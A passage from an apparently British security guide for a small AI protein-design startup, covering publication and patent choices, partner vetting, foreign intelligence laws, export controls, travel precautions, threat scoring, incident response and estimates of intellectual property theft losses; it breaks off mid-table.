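| Choice | What it protects | What it reveals | When the company can't go back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish | Credit for the work, and freedom to use it, because nobody can validly patent the same thing later | Everything in the paper | On the day of publication |
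| Patent | The right to stop others using the invention, for up to 20 years, in countries that grant the patent | How to make the invention work | When the patent office publishes the application, usually after 18 months |
| Keep secret | A lead over rivals and a legal claim against thieves, but nothing against a rival who makes the same discovery | Nothing | When the secret leaks, or a rival publishes or patents it |

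A company can keep its research secret, then apply for a patent, then publish, but it can't reverse the order. In most countries, inventors who publish first lose the right to a patent. The United States gives them a year after publication to apply, but they may already have lost their rights everywhere else. A conference talk or poster can count as publication, so CPNI advises researchers to look for anything patentable before they speak or publish.

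Suppose the example company finds that training its model on proteins that failed in the laboratory, as well as successful ones, raises the share of new designs that work from 10% to 25%. The company should keep this method secret for now. A patent would protect it poorly, because the company would have to explain the method in the application and could rarely prove that a rival was using it on private servers. If the company published the method, any rival with its own failed experiments could try it within days.

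A method kept secret probably won't stay exclusive for long. If there is a 30% chance each year that a rival makes the same discovery, the chance that the company still has the method to itself after three years is 0.7^3, or about 34%. The company might review every six months whether to keep the method secret, and publish once it thinks others are close, because being first to publish would then bring more benefit than the remaining lead.

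One of the new designs is an enzyme that still works at 80°C. A patent suits it much better than secrecy, because once it is on sale a customer can analyse it and work out its sequence. The company can also publish the 25% success rate and the list of test proteins, which would impress investors and recruits without explaining the training method.

#### How much openness costs

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper in Nature on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules they bind to, but withheld the code needed to reproduce the results. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter complaining that they couldn't properly test the model or build on it. By September the Chinese company Baidu and the American startup Chai Discovery had released similar models. DeepMind released its code in November for non-commercial use.

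Withholding the code therefore gave DeepMind only a few months' lead over capable rivals who had read the paper. A startup trying to sign its first customers might still find a lead like that very valuable.

The letter's signatories wanted scrutiny and faster science, and a startup benefits from both. Outside scientists might notice that the example company's 25% success rate depends on unusually easy test proteins, and it is better for the company to learn this before a customer does. Its model was also trained on free public databases filled by other scientists. Publishing also helps with recruitment, because researchers build their reputations on papers and many good ones won't join a company that forbids publishing.

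A short delay is most justified just before publication, when it gives the company time to apply for patents and remove details that the paper doesn't need. Some findings, such as a way to make a toxin more stable, may be too dangerous to publish.

Delaying publication becomes a problem when the delay has no deadline. CPNI describes a university that consults its sponsors about each paper and has a set process for resolving disagreements. The example company could give one person 30 days to review each paper, after which the authors may submit it unless that person has given a written reason not to. A 30-day wait would do little harm in most fields, and the rule would stop a cautious founder from blocking every paper.

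### Four questions about a partner

NPSA advises founders to ask before any partnership why they are collaborating, with whom, what they will share and how they will protect it. The same questions apply to investors, but a research partner often needs samples and data rather than financial accounts. Suppose the example company can test only ten proteins a month and a foreign university offers to test 50 in five weeks.

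Accepting the foreign offer would save the company nearly four months. But if a laboratory it already trusts could do the same work for £10,000 more, the offer might not be worth the extra checks.

The US counterintelligence center suggests asking whether a research partner has links to foreign militaries, police or security services, where its money comes from, and whether its government could make it hand over data. Ordinary financial checks can miss these problems. In one of CPNI's examples, a university agreed to work on face recognition with an overseas university after checking its finances and compliance with export law. A year later, a newspaper exposed the partner's work with its country's military and police on surveillance and repression. The details were already well publicised, so an internet search should have found them.

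A research partnership can harm people outside it. In *Safeguarding Academia*, the US center describes an American professor who shared genetic data with Chinese researchers. China's Ministry of Public Security later used the data to profile and monitor Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A company with medical or genetic data has to consider how a partner could use the data against the people it describes, as well as what the company itself could lose.

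The foreign laboratory needs only the 50 proteins and instructions for testing them, not the model, the other designs or the customer's name. The company can label the proteins with numbers instead of descriptions of their purpose, although the laboratory could still work out their sequences.

The contract with a research partner should specify who may see the results, who owns them, and when the partner must return or destroy any samples. The company should share files through a separate folder and end the partner's access on a fixed date, because a partner that breaks its promises probably won't return anything. In longer partnerships, regular meetings can also cover security. CPNI describes a university that discussed staff changes and visiting researchers with its sponsors every quarter.

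#### What a non-disclosure agreement can do

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which one side promises to keep the other's information confidential and use it only for an agreed purpose. The US center calls NDAs a useful deterrent and fallback, but says they are unlikely to stop someone hostile from the start.

The threat of damages deters commercial rivals better than states because a rival is more likely to have to pay. Suppose a partner could earn £1 million by misusing a secret and would owe £3 million if the company proved it and collected the damages. A rival in the same country might have a 40% chance of paying, so its expected penalty would be £1.2 million, more than it could gain. An institute abroad that works for a security service might have a 2% chance of paying, so its expected penalty would be only £60,000. A rival also has to sell its product where customers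 and courts can examine it, whereas a state can use the technology in a closed laboratory or a weapon.

An NDA is still worth signing with any partner, because it helps show that the company took reasonable steps to keep its secrets. Founders should check when it ends. If a five-year agreement covers the results of the company's failed experiments, the partner may be free to use them in year six.

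Even a willing partner may be unable to keep its promise, because its government can order it to hand over what it knows.

### How far Chinese law compels companies

China passed its National Intelligence Law in June 2017. Under Article 7, organisations and citizens must support and cooperate with state intelligence work "according to law". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand that help. NPSA's *Countries and Conferences* (2024), a travel guide for academics, warns that this may reduce researchers' control over anything they share with Chinese people or organisations. The US version of *Secure Innovation* states that the law doesn't allow anyone to refuse.

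China's National Intelligence Law is unclear about whether people can refuse to help with intelligence work. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, points out that no article expressly gives them a right to refuse, though that isn't quite the same as forbidding refusal. Officials can punish anyone who "obstructs" intelligence work, and the law doesn't define obstruction, so a manager who politely declined to help couldn't be sure of avoiding punishment. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help but kept "organizations", and Tanner notes that officials could also approach a company's staff as individuals.

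The dispute became public over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun gave Huawei an opinion that Chinese law couldn't compel the company to gather intelligence against its customers' interests. The London firm Clifford Chance called the analysis sound but noted that it wasn't authorised to advise on Chinese law. Other lawyers disagreed and said the law was untested in this area, according to the Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*. Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reports that Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, reviewed the opinion and concluded that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor.

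Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School argued in 2024 that Western critics read too much into China's intelligence law. He also argued that the law's wording matters little, because the Chinese state has many other ways to put pressure on a company. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* supports part of this by describing the law as codifying existing practice. If Daum is right, a legal opinion that the law is narrow shouldn't reassure a startup very much.

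Western governments can compel companies too. In early 2025 the British government reportedly secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud data, and Apple challenged the order before a tribunal. Tanner notes that American companies have often gone to court over intelligence requests, while the Chinese law sets out no procedure for suspending an improper demand.

A founder doesn't need to settle the legal argument. Even if Zhong Lun is right, a Chinese partner would have to refuse its own security services to protect the startup's research, and few companies anywhere would risk that for a small foreign firm. But the law covers every Chinese business, so it isn't evidence that anyone has approached a particular partner. The founder can ask what would happen if the partner had to hand over everything it held. The example company might accept that risk for the 50 proteins, but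 it shouldn't for the model weights.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warns that Chinese law may force Chinese nationals who work in China for American companies to help China's intelligence services. An employee who tries to protect the company could be punished. A startup with an office in China can help protect both its employees and itself by giving that office only the information it needs.

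#### Russia's interception system

Russia can collect communications without asking the company or its partner for anything. Under its System of Operative Search Measures (SORM), every communications provider in Russia must install equipment that lets the Federal Security Service (FSB) monitor traffic. According to NPSA, this traffic includes calls, texts, social media, web browsing and metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when. The system covers communications into and out of Russia as well as within it.

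The FSB doesn't have to tell providers what it is monitoring, so even an honest provider can't warn its customers. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's interception rules lacked adequate safeguards against abuse. According to the US version of Secure Innovation, the FSB can also demand data stored in Russia and stop whoever holds it from telling the owner.

End-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo, hides what people say but not that they are in contact. It also doesn't help if the FSB has the recipient's phone. A startup with a contractor in Moscow should therefore keep secrets out of ordinary calls and emails, and store nothing important in Russia.

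### When a call is an export

Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of goods and knowledge with military or other dangerous uses. They also cover intangible transfers, in which nothing physical crosses a border. If an engineer in London explains controlled technology to a partner in Singapore on a video call, the explanation can be an export. Giving the partner access to a shared folder can also be an export, even if the server stays in Britain, and so can carrying the files abroad on a laptop. Doing any of these without a required licence can be a crime.

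Most of the example company's work probably needs no export licence, since governments control only listed technologies and some unlisted ones that could help build weapons. But the British list includes technology for producing certain toxins, such as ricin. If a customer asked for a harmless version of one of these toxins to use in a vaccine, the company would have to check whether it needed a licence before discussing the work with anyone abroad.

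Export controls don't cover research that is already public or that the researchers are going to publish, according to CPNI, so much academic work is exempt. Founders from universities can easily miss that they may lose this exemption once they decide to keep a method secret. A weekly call with an old colleague overseas that was legal last year may now need a licence.

Export licensing mistakes can go uncorrected for years. CPNI describes a university that discovered many of its existing agreements with overseas institutions should have gone through licensing. It had to pause some research programmes while it applied for licences and stop others entirely. The example company could avoid this by checking each new project against the control list and recording who will receive technical information and in which country. If it isn't clear whether a project needs a licence, the company can ask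 the Export Control Joint Unit, the British government's licensing body. American rules may also apply if the work uses technology from the United States.

### Travelling with devices and secrets

NPSA warns that customs officers in some countries can legally take a traveller's laptop and copy everything on it. With a fast connection, copying 256 gigabytes takes less than ten minutes. Encryption protects the data on a laptop stolen from a hotel room, but may not help when an officer demands the password. The surest protection is to leave the data at home. This is sensible on any trip, since American border officers search devices too.

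Hotels are also risky. Staff may have the codes to room safes, and NPSA advises travellers to keep devices with them where possible. *Foreign Travel Vulnerability*, an older American defence leaflet, warns that security services in some countries record what visitors do in their rooms and may use the recordings to recruit them later. The University of Toronto's *Travelers Safety Handbook Quick Reference Guide* (2026) includes a scenario in which a researcher's phone picks up malware from a hotel USB port. Confirmed cases of this are very rare, but travellers can easily avoid the risk by carrying a wall charger.

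Spies can also learn a lot just by talking to people. In another of the Toronto scenarios, new contacts at a conference invite a Canadian professor to dinner and ask about upcoming grants and collaborators. The professor keeps the conversation on published work. Travellers find this easier if they decide in advance what they won't discuss.

The worst risk is to the travellers themselves. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug maker Astellas to three and a half years in prison for spying. China published little of the evidence, so outsiders can't judge the verdict. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025) notes that Chinese security laws define national security broadly. This makes it hard for a visitor to know what is safe to ask or collect. NPSA adds that some travellers may face more pressure because of their nationality. A company should let any employee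 turn down a trip without giving a reason, instead of deciding who is at risk.

The example company could keep one spare laptop for trips and follow the same routine each time:

- Before leaving, load only the slides and documents the trip needs, and check them for export controls and unpatented inventions. Update the laptop, encrypt it if local law allows, and suspend the traveller's access to the weights and laboratory results. Agree what they may discuss and whom they should call if something goes wrong.
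- During the trip, keep devices close, restart them daily and don't plug in gifts such as memory sticks. Check the local rules before using a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the connection home. Refuse intrusive questions politely, and don't sign anything the company hasn't read. Tell the company immediately if an official takes a device away, even for a few minutes.
- After returning, don't connect the laptop to the office network. Central Washington University advises wiping devices or restoring them from a clean backup first, and changing any passwords used on the trip. Ask the traveller about unusual contacts or questions while they still remember them, then restore their normal access.

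The routine takes perhaps two or three hours per trip, and a refurbished laptop costs about £300. The company could skip the wipe after a weekend in a country it considers low-risk. But it should suspend access to the model weights on every trip, because a traveller who can open them from a hotel room is in effect carrying them.

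## Turning the guidance into a security plan for a small company

*'Expect to be spied on'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Ken McCallum of MI5 told technology startups to "expect to be spied on by foreign actors and sort your cybersecurity". Adopting every defence at once would leave a company of 15 people little time for other work for months, so its plan has to put the defences in order of priority.

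The five principles of Secure Innovation start with the threats. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Quick Start Guide* (2024), a short companion to the American version, uses a more practical order: appoint a security lead, list the assets, then assess the risks. The example company can do all three in its first week.

### The security lead and the three critical assets

Suppose the company's board has a chief executive, a chief scientist, an operations director and one outside director. The chief executive would be a poor choice as security lead, because whoever is raising money is under the most pressure to show investors more files. The chief scientist is one of the three experts who can open the model weights, and would be enforcing the rules on themselves. The operations director would be a better choice, because handling hiring, contracts and the office already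 involves them in most decisions that affect security.

The job takes about two hours a week, or £5,200 a year if an hour of staff time costs £50. An engineer does the technical work. The board gives the operations director written authority to suspend anyone's access, including the chief executive's, without asking first.

The American guide suggests identifying critical assets by asking how the business would suffer if an asset were "lost or destroyed". That question covers fires and ransomware, but a spy can take a copy and leave the original in place, so the company should also ask what would happen if a rival had a copy.

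The three main assets are the weights, the laboratory results and the training method. Part of the method is in code and notes, and the rest is in the three experts' heads. A rival that had the method could keep up with each new version.

The customer list doesn't qualify, but the protein targets that customers send in confidence come closer, since some customers would leave or sue if their targets leaked. The company can store the targets with the laboratory results at almost no extra cost.

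### Scoring the threats

The directors score each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence, then multiply the two. To check the result, they also convert the scores into money, using guesses for the probabilities and losses. Likelihoods of 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for a 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% chance in a year. Consequences of 1, 3, 4 and 5 stand for losses of £5,000, £200,000, £1 million and £4 million.

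| Threat | Likelihood | Consequence | Score | Expected yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Departing employee copies critical files | 3 | 5 | 15 | £400,000 |
| Hacker with a stolen password reaches the laboratory results | 3 | 5 | 15 | £400,000 |
| Poisoned software package takes the training code | 3 | 4 | 12 | £100,000 |
| Investor learns the training method and withdraws | 2 | 4 | 8 | £30,000 |
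| Customer trains a rival model on the designs | 2 | 3 | 6 | £6,000 |
| Foreign intelligence service reaches the weights through an unknown software flaw | 1 | 5 | 5 | £40,000 |
| Burglar takes an encrypted laptop | 4 | 1 | 4 | £1,500 |

The scores wrongly rank the copying customer above the intelligence service, although the expected loss from the customer is nearly seven times smaller. This happens because each step up either scale multiplies the real likelihood or loss several times, while the score rises by only one step. Founders can use scores to start the discussion, but they should set priorities by expected loss.

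The top two threats would still rank above the others even if the directors had overestimated each of them by a factor of three. The company can address both in much the same way, by letting fewer people open the critical files and detecting when someone copies them.

For each critical asset, the NPSA booklet recommends a barrier, a limit on who has access, and some means of detecting unauthorised access. The weights go on a separate server with a daily cap on outgoing data, and two of the three experts must approve any copy. The laboratory results go into a database that has no export function and sends an alert if anyone looks up more than 50 results in a day. Only the experts and the laboratory manager can use it. The training code goes into its own storage, which only the experts can access and which sends an alert if someone downloads all of the code.

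### The plan by stage

Each group of measures is tied to an event, so the plan still works if the company gains an overseas customer before an investor. The costs are illustrative.

| Stage | Measure | Who does it | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First week | Choose the lead, list assets, score threats | Three executive directors | 12 hours |
| | Move the critical assets to separate storage, delete stray copies | Two engineers | 32 hours |
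| | Multi-factor login, updates and alerts | One engineer | 16 hours and £1,200 |
| | Free action plan, sign-up for free warnings, incident plan | Operations director | 4 hours |
| First outside hire | Checks on the new engineer and the five people already in high-risk roles | Operations director | 10 hours and £1,800 |
| | Contract clauses on confidentiality and inventions | Lawyer | £1,000 |
| | One-hour briefing for all staff | Operations director | 16 hours in total |
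| First funding round | Cyber Essentials | One engineer | 24 hours and up to £150 |
| | Part-funded security review | Operations director | 20 hours and £500 |
| | Investor checks, red lines, staged disclosure | Operations director and lawyer | 40 hours and £3,000 |
| First overseas customer | Export and foreign-law checks | Operations director and lawyer | 8 hours and £2,000 |
| | Limits on each customer's requests | One engineer | 40 hours |
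| | Spare laptop and travel routine | Whoever travels | £300, plus 3 hours a trip |
| Fifty staff | Full-time security manager | New employee | £80,000 a year |
| | Outside testing and an incident response contract | Specialist firms | £15,000 a year |

The first four stages cost about £21,000 including staff time, far below the £216,000 that the earlier calculation gave as the best spend.

In the first week, the company leaves the customer list and the accounts on the ordinary shared drive. It also writes no formal security policy, because a 30-page document would take longer than moving the weights and nobody would read it. According to Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan*, the free online action plan has 25 questions, takes five to ten minutes and is aimed at technology firms of up to 50 people. The operations director should fill it in after listing the assets,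 so that the answers focus on the right things. The UK cyber centre's free Early Warning service tells companies about signs of malicious activity involving their internet addresses.

When the company makes its first outside hire, someone none of the founders already knew, it checks the newcomer and the five people already in high-risk roles at the same time, so the newcomer isn't singled out. The newcomer gets only test data for the first month. The company doesn't look at anyone's private social media, and people in low-risk roles get only an identity check and one reference. According to NPSA figures in the UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property* (2025), 55% of companies don't screen new staff at all, and 39% have only one protective measure in place.

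The funding round is a good time to get Cyber Essentials, because investors may ask for evidence of basic security. A 75% government discount has cut the price to between £80 and £125 plus VAT, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). The offer runs until March 2027 or until the money runs out, and isn't open to companies that have held the certificate in the past four years (Chapman, *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification*, 2026). Companies that have a part-funded security review also get a £300 voucher towards the certificate. The discount saves more than the voucher only if the full price is above £400.

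At this stage the company skips Cyber Essentials Plus and doesn't insist on the name of every limited partner in a fund.

Suppose the first overseas customer is a drug maker in Singapore. The customer sends requests to the model, which stays on the company's server in Britain. The company refuses to install the weights on the customer's machines, although this will lose it some sales, and it opens no foreign office. The US counterintelligence center advises companies to register patents and other rights before they enter a market. For the heat-resistant enzyme, that means deciding before the usual deadlines for foreign applications pass whether to seek a patent in Singapore.

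At 50 staff, some employees hardly know each other, and the founders can no longer rely on noticing that something is wrong. A security manager now costs £1,600 per employee, compared with about £5,300 at 15 staff. The operations director remains the board member responsible for security. The company still doesn't build its own night-time monitoring team, because covering all 168 hours of the week would take at least five people working normal hours, and a specialist firm can watch many companies at once.

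### A one-page incident plan

NPSA tells founders to assume that somebody will eventually breach their security. Its booklet says a basic plan needs contact details, clear responsibilities, rules for passing decisions upwards, a record of what people find and do, and a way to learn from the incident. The US counterintelligence center adds contingencies in case a key person is unavailable. The example company can fit all of this on one page:

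- In charge: the operations director, or the chief executive if the operations director doesn't answer within 15 minutes. If either is under suspicion, the outside director takes over.
- Allowed without permission: either administrator may suspend any account, cancel any access key and disconnect any machine.
- Needs permission from the person in charge: stopping the service to customers, accusing anybody, calling the police, or speaking to journalists.
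- Phone numbers: the lawyer, insurer, cloud provider, IT contractor, a forensic examiner, the police and the UK cyber centre.
- How to talk: by phone or in a separate chat group, since an intruder may be reading company email.
- Record: one person writes down every action, who took it and when.
- Deadlines: 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk. Insurance policies and customer contracts may set others.
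- Afterwards: a meeting within two weeks that changes at least one thing.

The company should keep a printed copy, because ransomware could lock the digital one.

### A departing engineer's download

At 10:00 on a Monday, one of the three experts, an engineer, gives notice. An administrator begins the usual review of the past year's uploads and by 10:30 finds that the engineer's laptop sent 2,300 files to a personal cloud account at 19:20 on Friday. The files include all the training code and a spreadsheet of 120 laboratory results. The engineer had looked up about ten results a day, well below the alert's limit of 50. The upload did trigger an alert, which was emailed to the two administrators, but neither had read it.

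In the first hour, the administrator phones the operations director, who starts the record. The administrator suspends the engineer's accounts and access keys but deletes nothing, then saves the logs where the engineer can't reach them. A colleague collects the laptop and locks it away. The IT contractor shouldn't take even a quick look at it, because opening files can change the dates that show when the engineer last used them. Nobody should log in to the engineer's personal account either, even if the laptop's browser has saved the password, because in Britain that would probably be a crime.

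The operations director then calls the lawyer, and two people talk to the engineer before lunch. They ask what the files are for and who else has them. The engineer may have an innocent explanation, since engineers do keep samples of their work to show future employers, but 120 unpublished results would be an unusual choice for that purpose.

The company should ask the engineer to leave the files alone until an independent examiner has copied the account, checked whether the files were shared, and removed the company's material. Having the engineer delete everything immediately would destroy evidence of any sharing, and the company would still have to take the engineer's word that the files were gone, as Google did when it accepted a signed statement from Linwei Ding. If the engineer refuses, the company's lawyer can ask a court to order these steps.

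By the end of the first day, the company should have kept:

- the alert and the logs in their original form
- the laptop, with a note of everyone who has handled it and when
- a list of the copied files with their digital fingerprints, so that the company can recognise a copy elsewhere
- the engineer's contract, confidentiality agreement and record of security training
- proof that only a few people could open the files, which a court may want as evidence of reasonable steps to keep them secret

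The same day, the operations director tells the board, the insurer and any customer whose confidential targets were among the files. The company needs to notify the data protection regulator only if the files contained personal data and the breach puts people at risk. Protein results are not personal data, but a spreadsheet of staff or customer contacts would be.

Whether to call the police depends partly on who might benefit from the copied files. British courts don't treat information as property that someone can steal, so the police may have little to investigate when an employee copies files to help a competitor, unless the employee also committed hacking or fraud. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power without authority, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. If the engineer is joining a state-owned company or has applied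 to a foreign talent programme, the company should tell the police and NPSA that day. It should not call them because an employee has a foreign passport or took a holiday abroad.

If no foreign state seems to be involved, the company will mostly depend on the civil courts, where a judge can order the engineer to return the files and not use them. Going to court can cost tens of thousands of pounds. That is probably worth paying for the full training code, but it wouldn't be for the customer list.

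At the meeting afterwards, the company decides to send alerts to both administrators' phones, because the alert had gone unread for nearly 63 hours. The database will also send an alert when anyone looks up more than 100 results in a month, which would have caught the engineer before the upload.

Staff can rehearse a case like this in 90 minutes. ARIA expects the companies it funds to practise their plans routinely and directs them to Exercise in a Box, a free tool from the UK cyber centre. It also suggests they consider paying a specialist in advance to be on call for incidents. The example company waits until it has 50 staff to do this.

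### Why firms hesitate to report

A founder raising a funding round may fear that an investor who hears about a theft will lower the price or withdraw. Drug makers might stop sending their targets. Telling MI5 that someone took the training code through an ordinary cloud account while two people ignored the alert is also embarrassing. Some founders worry about losing control, since a criminal case can take years and the police may need to keep the laptop.

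Founders who hide a known theft from investors could be sued if it comes out later, because they usually have to sign statements about the company's condition when they raise money. They would do better to explain what happened and what they have changed.

A company can report a theft to a security agency without making it public. The UK cyber centre's *Cyber security advice for small to medium sized organisations* links to an online form for reporting incidents. Under a 2023 agreement with the data protection regulator, the centre doesn't pass on what a company reports in confidence unless the company consents. The regulator also said it would consider reducing penalties for companies that work with the centre after an attack.

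Reporting an incident to a government agency may bring the company practical help. If hackers are responsible, the agency may have seen the same group elsewhere and know where it usually hides a second way in. If an employee is suspected of working for a foreign state, only the authorities can check whether that person's new employer appears in other cases. A prompt report also gives the company a dated record to show its insurer or a court.

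Much of the benefit of reporting goes to other companies, however. If a group is attacking 20 startups in the same way, the first one to report has already lost its files, and the other 19 get the warning. Agencies could make reporting more attractive by telling each company what its report led to, even if only in general terms. In the meantime, the example company should report anything that suggests a hacker or a foreign state is involved. If an engineer cooperates and has shared nothing, the company can reasonably handle the matter privately after telling its insurer and anyone else it must notify by law or contract.

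### Britain's part-funded security reviews

A founder may want an expert to review the plan before anything goes wrong. In Britain, a Secure Innovation Security Review costs £3,000, of which the company pays £500 and the government £2,500. More than 300 grants are available until 31 January 2027, first come, first served, according to *Secure Innovation Security Reviews* by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The government plans to reach up to 1,000 companies by 2029.

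Besides meeting the size limit, applicants must be registered and trading in Britain. They must also work in a sensitive area under the National Security and Investment Act or in one of several priority industries. The example company qualifies through both artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. It should apply before the January deadline even if its funding round won't begin until the spring, although applications will probably reopen in the next financial year.

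The company chooses a reviewer from an approved list of chartered security professionals, registered security specialists and cyber advisers, all trained on the scheme by NPSA and the UK cyber centre. The reviewer visits the company and examines six areas: who is responsible for security, the security culture, how the company manages risk, its cyber security, its suppliers and partners, and how it handles incidents. The company then gets a written report with recommendations, and the reviewer follows up after six months to see what has improved.

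The reviewer might notice that the operations director has no deputy, or that the landlord's cleaners have a key to the laboratory. But £3,000 pays for only a few days of an expert's time, including the visit, the report and the follow-up. It doesn't cover the improvements the reviewer recommends, or penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems with its permission.

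Companies get no certificate or logo after the review, because nobody tests whether they have followed the advice. Innovate UK explains this and lets companies mention that they have had a review. An investor who hears that a company has had one should ask to see which recommendations it has carried out.

Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement* reports that some companies applied because they feared cyberattacks, and others because they wanted to show customers that they took security seriously. Business West helps deliver the scheme, and participants' satisfaction does not show that the reviews prevent theft. Still, £500 is a good price for a company that has never had an outside opinion. The review report lists the company's weaknesses, so the operations director should store it as carefully as the laboratory results. Selected officials at the agencies behind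 the scheme can also see it.

### What the other four countries offer

The five governments share the same principles, but their guidance for companies differs in length and audience. New Zealand published a 33-page guide for startups in 2024, while Australia's security intelligence agency, ASIO, issued a two-page "placemat", according to iStart's *The spies guide to keeping secrets*. Canada's company guidance is a single page, according to the Canadian government's catalogue. It is also meant for researchers and university leaders, whom Britain advises separately through Trusted Research.

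Australia provides much more detail on investors. The Department of Home Affairs' *Investee Due Diligence Guidance* is a 33-page guide for small and medium-sized companies that want to check where an investor's money comes from. It warns that startups may lack the resources for thorough checks and are more susceptible to time pressure from investors. The department also runs TechFIT, a taskforce that supports technology companies. It lists a further ASIO tool for assessing foreign partners, and its *Australian Government Due Diligence Resource Summary* directs companies to an ASIO portal with reports. Founders have to know that these resources exist before they can ask for them, because companies must request the tool by email and the portal's reports are not public.

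For companies that suspect a security threat, the Government of Canada has listed a police line for suspicious people and incidents, the intelligence service for less urgent threats to national security, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security for computer problems. A case like that of the example company's departing engineer could involve all three, so a Canadian founder should decide in advance whom to call first.

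The American set includes the quick start guide, travel advice, example scenarios and separate advice on checking partners and investors. It is about as thorough as the British material, but Britain also offers a part-funded visit from an expert. For a founder with little time, that visit and the 25-question action plan make Britain's support the most useful of the five. Founders elsewhere can read the British documents for free, but they need local advice on employment, privacy and export law.

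### How good is the guidance?

The British booklet rightly tells founders to protect a few critical assets first, which is the most important step. It also treats the security of people, buildings and computers as one problem. A company that followed it would encrypt its server, lock the server room and know who had a key. Founders can read the booklet in half an hour, and most of its advice costs little to follow.

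NPSA says that protection can cost less than founders expect, but its booklet gives no prices and barely indicates what to do first. ARIA's checklist for the companies it funds is better on priorities because it separates fundamental actions from strongly advised ones. But it lists signing up for warnings and filling in the action plan as fundamental, and basic cyber security measures as only "strongly advised". A company should put basic measures such as multi-factor login in place before it fills in any questionnaire.

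Some of the advice about staff is too broad to use. The US counterintelligence center lists debt and unexplained wealth among the possible signs of a disgruntled insider. A founder can't find out about either without prying, and a startup probably employs people with student loans and people who made money on shares in their last company.

The British booklet also doesn't mention model weights or warn founders that customers can copy a model through its answers. Its advice to back up critical data regularly, ideally automatically, can make weights easier to steal. A company that kept weekly backups of its weights for a year would have 52 extra copies for somebody to steal. Finished weights don't change, so two encrypted copies are enough.

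Other documents fill some of this gap. Nevo and colleagues at RAND discuss securing weights in detail, though mainly for the largest developers. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK cyber centre and its partners published in 2023, covers protecting models from theft, keeping logs and preparing for incidents. In *Secure AI infrastructure*, the British government has also asked companies and researchers for information on protecting AI systems, including against indirect attempts to extract models. A founder who reads only the startup guidance won't find any of this, so adding a page on weights and distillation would help AI startups more than another general warning about hostile states.

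The booklet also offers too little to companies without an office. It recommends swipe cards and locked rooms, and its advice for shared offices assumes that staff work in one. It covers public Wi-Fi and lost devices, but doesn't explain how to confirm the identity of an engineer nobody has met, or how a manager would notice a change in someone who appears only on video calls. The security review requires an in-person site visit, and it is unclear where that would take place if all 15 staff worked from home. Such a company could bring everyone together twice a year, check identity documents at the first meeting, and keep critical files off home computers.

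The booklet, published in 2023, also leaves out AI coding tools, understandably, since most of them only suggested code then. It advises giving access only to "those people who need it", which doesn't cover coding assistants, though they can now usually open whatever their engineers can. The example company should therefore include assistants in its list of who can open each critical asset. It could approve one assistant for ordinary code, check how long the provider keeps what engineers type, and ban assistants from the machines that hold the weights and laboratory results. Setting this up would take an engineer about half a day, and engineers would lose some of the speed the tools give them.

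## What is known about losses, and whether protection works

Published estimates of what the United States loses each year to intellectual property theft range from about $10 billion to $600 billion. They differ mainly in what they count and assume, and none measures losses at startups. The evidence is better on what happens to large companies after a theft and on what a thief can gain. Hardly anyone has tested whether the recommended protections work.

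### Why the damage is hard to measure

Many victims never notice a theft, and others notice but keep quiet. Security agencies know most about the thefts they stopped, which did the least harm. Even when a theft is certain, its effect on later sales is hard to separate from the effects of a weak product or a recession.

It is also unclear what to count as a loss, and different definitions can give very different figures for the same theft. In 2021 a US court convicted a development manager at a drinks company of conspiring to steal formulas for can linings that don't contain the chemical BPA. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025) reports that the formulas had cost nearly $120 million to develop, and that the manager's planned company abroad could have earned about $17 million a year from them. The owners still had the formulas, so they hadn't lost the $120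 million. They would have lost only the profit on any sales the new company took from them, which might be nothing if they had never planned to sell in that country.

Security agencies also pay for some of the best-known estimates, and a large figure helps them get attention and funding. The figures may still be right, and the agencies hold evidence that nobody else has, but outsiders often can't check it.

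### Estimates for the United States

In 2017 the US Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, an independent group of former officials, executives and academics, estimated the annual cost of intellectual property theft at $225 billion to $600 billion. Trade secret theft accounted for $180 billion to $540 billion of this, and most of the rest came from counterfeit goods and pirated software.

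The Commission based its trade secret figure on work by the accounting firm PwC, which had collected estimates of how much countries lose to crimes such as tax evasion, corruption and drug trafficking. PwC reasoned that trade secret theft would cost a similar share of the economy, between 1% and 3%, and the Commission applied those percentages to the United States. Nobody counted stolen secrets, so a higher estimate of tax evasion would raise the figure for trade secret theft even if the amount of theft had not changed.

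Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the security company McAfee also based their estimate on other crimes, but they compared intellectual property theft with other kinds of cybercrime and arrived at $10 billion to $12 billion a year. Their estimate leaves out theft by insiders, but that omission can't plausibly explain why the Commission's lowest figure for trade secrets is at least 15 times as high.

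The German trade association Bitkom surveyed 1,003 businesses in 2024 and estimated that data theft, industrial espionage and sabotage cost German companies €266.6 billion a year. Businesses that had suffered an incident attributed 20% of incidents to foreign intelligence services. Scaling survey answers up to a national total magnifies any errors in them. If each business in the sample represents 300 businesses, one manager who overstates a loss by €10 million adds €3 billion to the total.

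### Australia's A$12.5 billion

The Australian Institute of Criminology tried to count only espionage by or for states, and estimated that it cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in the year to June 2024. ASIO, the Australian security intelligence agency, commissioned and paid for the work. The published report itemises only about a third of the total, even at the top of each range:

| Cost | Highest estimate | Main assumption |
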